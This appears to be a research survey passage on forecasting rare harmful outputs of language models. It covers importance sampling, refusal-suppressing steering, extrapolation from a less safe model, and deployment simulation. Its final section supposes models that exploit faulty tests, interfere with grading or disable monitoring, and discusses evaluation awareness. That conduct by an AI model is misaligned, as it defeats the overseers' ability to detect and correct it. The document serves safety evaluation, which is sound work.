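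Jones and colleagues convert each p into the score −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies unusually large values, suggests that the highest scores often rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the number of queries in deployment.

Suppose p is one in a million for the riskiest of 100 queries and one in 10,000 for the riskiest of 1,000. The base-10 logarithm of p then goes from −6 to −4, shrinking in magnitude by a third. Extending the line means that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. This gives a forecast p of about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

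They tested this on Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, including smaller test sets, 72% of forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

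Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but covers only some of the ways a model could give dangerous information. In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for the keyword anywhere in them. Forecasts of the highest p were typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

The method has two main weaknesses. It fits only ten scores, so a forecast can change a lot depending on which queries are in the test set. It also assumes that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries, so although it accounts for the larger number of queries in deployment, it doesn't account for different kinds of queries.

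Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that the behavior occurs at least once during the deployment. This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce the behavior.

### Estimating a rate by making the behavior common

*Importance sampling* estimates the probability of a rare event by sampling from a different distribution in which the event is more common. Let p(y) be the probability of an answer y under the model the developer is testing, and q(y) its probability under the other distribution, called the *proposal*. The developer samples answers from q, gives each B answer a weight of p(y)/q(y) and every other answer a weight of zero, then averages the weights.

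Suppose that B has a one-in-10,000 chance under the model and a one-half chance under the proposal, and that the proposal makes every B answer more likely by the same factor. Each B answer then gets a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the proposal will be B answers, which gives the correct average of 0.0001. With 500 samples from the model, the developer would see no B answers 95% of the time.

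Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied the idea to random inputs. They used three small language models, always took the most likely next token, and asked how often a random input would produce a particular token. They used about 4.3 billion samples to measure the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events.

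The importance sampling methods were the most accurate. Their proposal distributions gave more weight to inputs that raised the target token's logit. The weighting used the same formula as the KL-regularized optimum, with the logit (or an approximation of it) as the reward and a temperature in place of β.

Wu and Hilton also tried a method that does not require finding an input that produces the event. It splits the model's internal activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. It may still be useful when searching for examples is infeasible. If a model computed a secure cryptographic hash, for instance, nobody could find an input that gave a chosen output, but that output's probability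 would be easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

These tests differ greatly from real misbehavior, which usually takes many tokens and depends on meaningful prompts. The scoring also helped the methods somewhat. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the error measures in earlier work are undefined when an estimate is zero, and that Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting the estimates using known true probabilities. A developer estimating an unknown rate would not have those probabilities.

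Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full answers. They built each proposal by adding a vector to the model's internal activity to make refusal less likely, and adjusted the vector's strength to keep the proposal close enough to the original model. Their estimates usually agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, so 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for estimating how often two models flattered users or made up facts.

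The comparison with 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000, so the one-in-eight-million figure in the rewording example was not checked directly. The experiments covered only single answers from models that do not reason before answering, and the method requires access to the model's weights.

Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests were also good predictors of how likely the rest were to include a request above a given risk level. But the rewordings were split at random, so both groups probably contained versions of the same requests. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests could be harder.

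The proposal also has to cover the different ways the model does B. If it produces only half of them, most estimates will be about half the true rate, with an occasional very large one when a missing kind of answer turns up. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to prevent this by changing the proposal's weights in small steps and limiting the changes when a few samples start to dominate the average. Unlike Angell and colleagues' approach, theirs does not need initial examples of B, but it does need a score for how close an answer is to B.

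The researchers tested more than 300 events on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after counting the computation needed to build the proposal. On the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That margin is wide, but it would be narrow enough to separate most of the rates in the first table. The researchers chose simply defined events so that they could check the true probabilities, and the results may not carry over to complex behavior in larger models.

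### Extrapolating from a less safe version

Developers often have an earlier or modified version of a model with less safety training, in which a harmful behavior is common. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use a series of mixtures between the two versions. At each token, they combine the logits as

α × original logits + (1 − α) × less safe logits

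so α = 0 is the less safe version and α = 1 is the original. They measure how often several mixtures comply with a harmful request, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate wherever it is below 50%, and extend the line to α = 1. If the rate were 30% at α = 0.5 and 3% at α = 0.7, for example, the forecast for the original model would be about 0.1%.

When one token decides between A and B, the log odds of B change in exact proportion to α. If B is rare, its log odds nearly equal its log probability, so its log probability plotted against α should be close to a straight line. For longer answers, this pattern is only an empirical observation by Pernice and Aranguri, who warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

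One experiment tested Qwen 3 4B against a version without its ability to refuse, using harmful requests that the original model refused in all 100 attempts. The task was to predict which of these requests the original would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts, and it did better than importance sampling.

The measure of success, AUROC, is the chance that the method ranks a request the model sometimes complies with above one it never complies with. A method that overestimated every rate by a factor of 100 would get the same score as one that was exactly right. The result is good evidence that the method can find the riskier requests, but weaker evidence that its estimated rates are accurate.

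### Estimating rates without the weights

Outside researchers usually can't see a commercial model's weights or logits. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only a model's answers to estimate how likely a random prompt is to produce a very long or repetitive one. For example, they keep the tenth of prompts with the most extreme answers, generate similar prompts whose answers also meet that cutoff, and repeat. If it takes three such steps to reach the target level, a random prompt's chance of reaching it is about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

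They applied the method to ten open models and, for very long answers, also to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An estimate needed as few as 200 answers. But they generated the prompts with a separate model that turned random numbers into tokens, and changing that model changed the estimates substantially. They therefore describe the results as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in use.

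A rate also doesn't show a developer what the rare cases look like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating realistic examples of a rare behavior in the same proportions as the model would produce them. It defines the behaviors by simple text patterns, which are easy to check, yet no method it tested was both efficient and faithful to those proportions. None of the earlier training methods did better than fine-tuning the model on real examples collected by ordinary sampling, and those examples are hardest to collect when the behavior is very rare.

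### Predictions checked after release

OpenAI has compared predicted rates of unwanted behavior with the rates it later observed in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of unwanted behavior. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their predictions before looking at the rates in real use, but after the model had been released.

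The table shows some of the results as cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Falsely claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

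Fifteen of the 20 predictions were within a factor of two of the observed rate, and only the calculator prediction was off by more than a factor of four. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of predicted and observed rates across three releases.

That correlation overstates how well the simulation predicts, because some behaviors are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88, while assuming that no rates had changed since GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87. By the researchers' planned measure, the simulation had a smaller error than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but not on average. It did better on larger changes, with a smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

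To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test software and the live product, such as how tools behaved. They calculate that without those differences, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This result is encouraging because developers can improve their test software. It also shows that a model's rate of misbehavior can depend heavily on details of the system around it.

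Researchers without access to private conversations can use public ones, though their predictions will be somewhat less accurate. Predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

### The same behavior from different motivations

These methods measure how often a model does something, but why it does it may matter when conditions change. According to the *behavioral selection model*, training strengthens whatever patterns inside an AI system lead to the behavior it selects. Different motivations can lead to the same behavior, so they can be equally successful in training.

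Suppose three coding models exploit faulty tests equally often. One has learned narrow habits that happened to earn reward. Another aims for high reward in any situation. The third aims for long-term power and earns high reward because developers are then more likely to deploy it. In ordinary use, the model with narrow habits may go on exploiting tests and do nothing worse. The reward-seeking model may find new ways to interfere with its grading. The power-seeking model may try to disable its monitoring if it gets a real opportunity. The developer could not have predicted these differences from how often the models exploited tests.

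This argument shows that the three outcomes are possible, but not how likely each one is. Training does not select perfectly, and models often finish it without adopting exploits that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. Their earlier training on human text also affects what they do, and the order in which they learned things may too. A very capable system might revise its goals by thinking about them, which an account based only on rewarded behavior leaves out.

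Observed rates still help predict behavior when conditions stay the same. With fixed weights and sampling settings, a model gives the same probabilities for the same input, whatever its motivation, so B's average rate will be the same in use as in testing if the inputs come from the same distribution. This requires tests with no clues that distinguish them from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations. Their simulated conversations are therefore a better basis for predicting behavior in ordinary use than traditional evaluations.

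New conditions can still change how often a behavior occurs, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose a model always tries to disable its monitoring when it has a real opportunity, and that opportunity arises in one conversation in ten million. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such case. If the developer then gave the model new permissions, so that the opportunity arose in one conversation in 10,000, the behavior would become a thousand times more common.

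Developers can look for differences in motivation by changing the incentives. For example, they can credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that aims for reward should accept, even if this leads the developers to retrain it. One that aims to be deployed should refuse, because accepting would make deployment less likely. But a model with the motivations the developers intended might also refuse, so this test is better at detecting reward-seeking than at ruling out a model that behaves well only until it is deployed.
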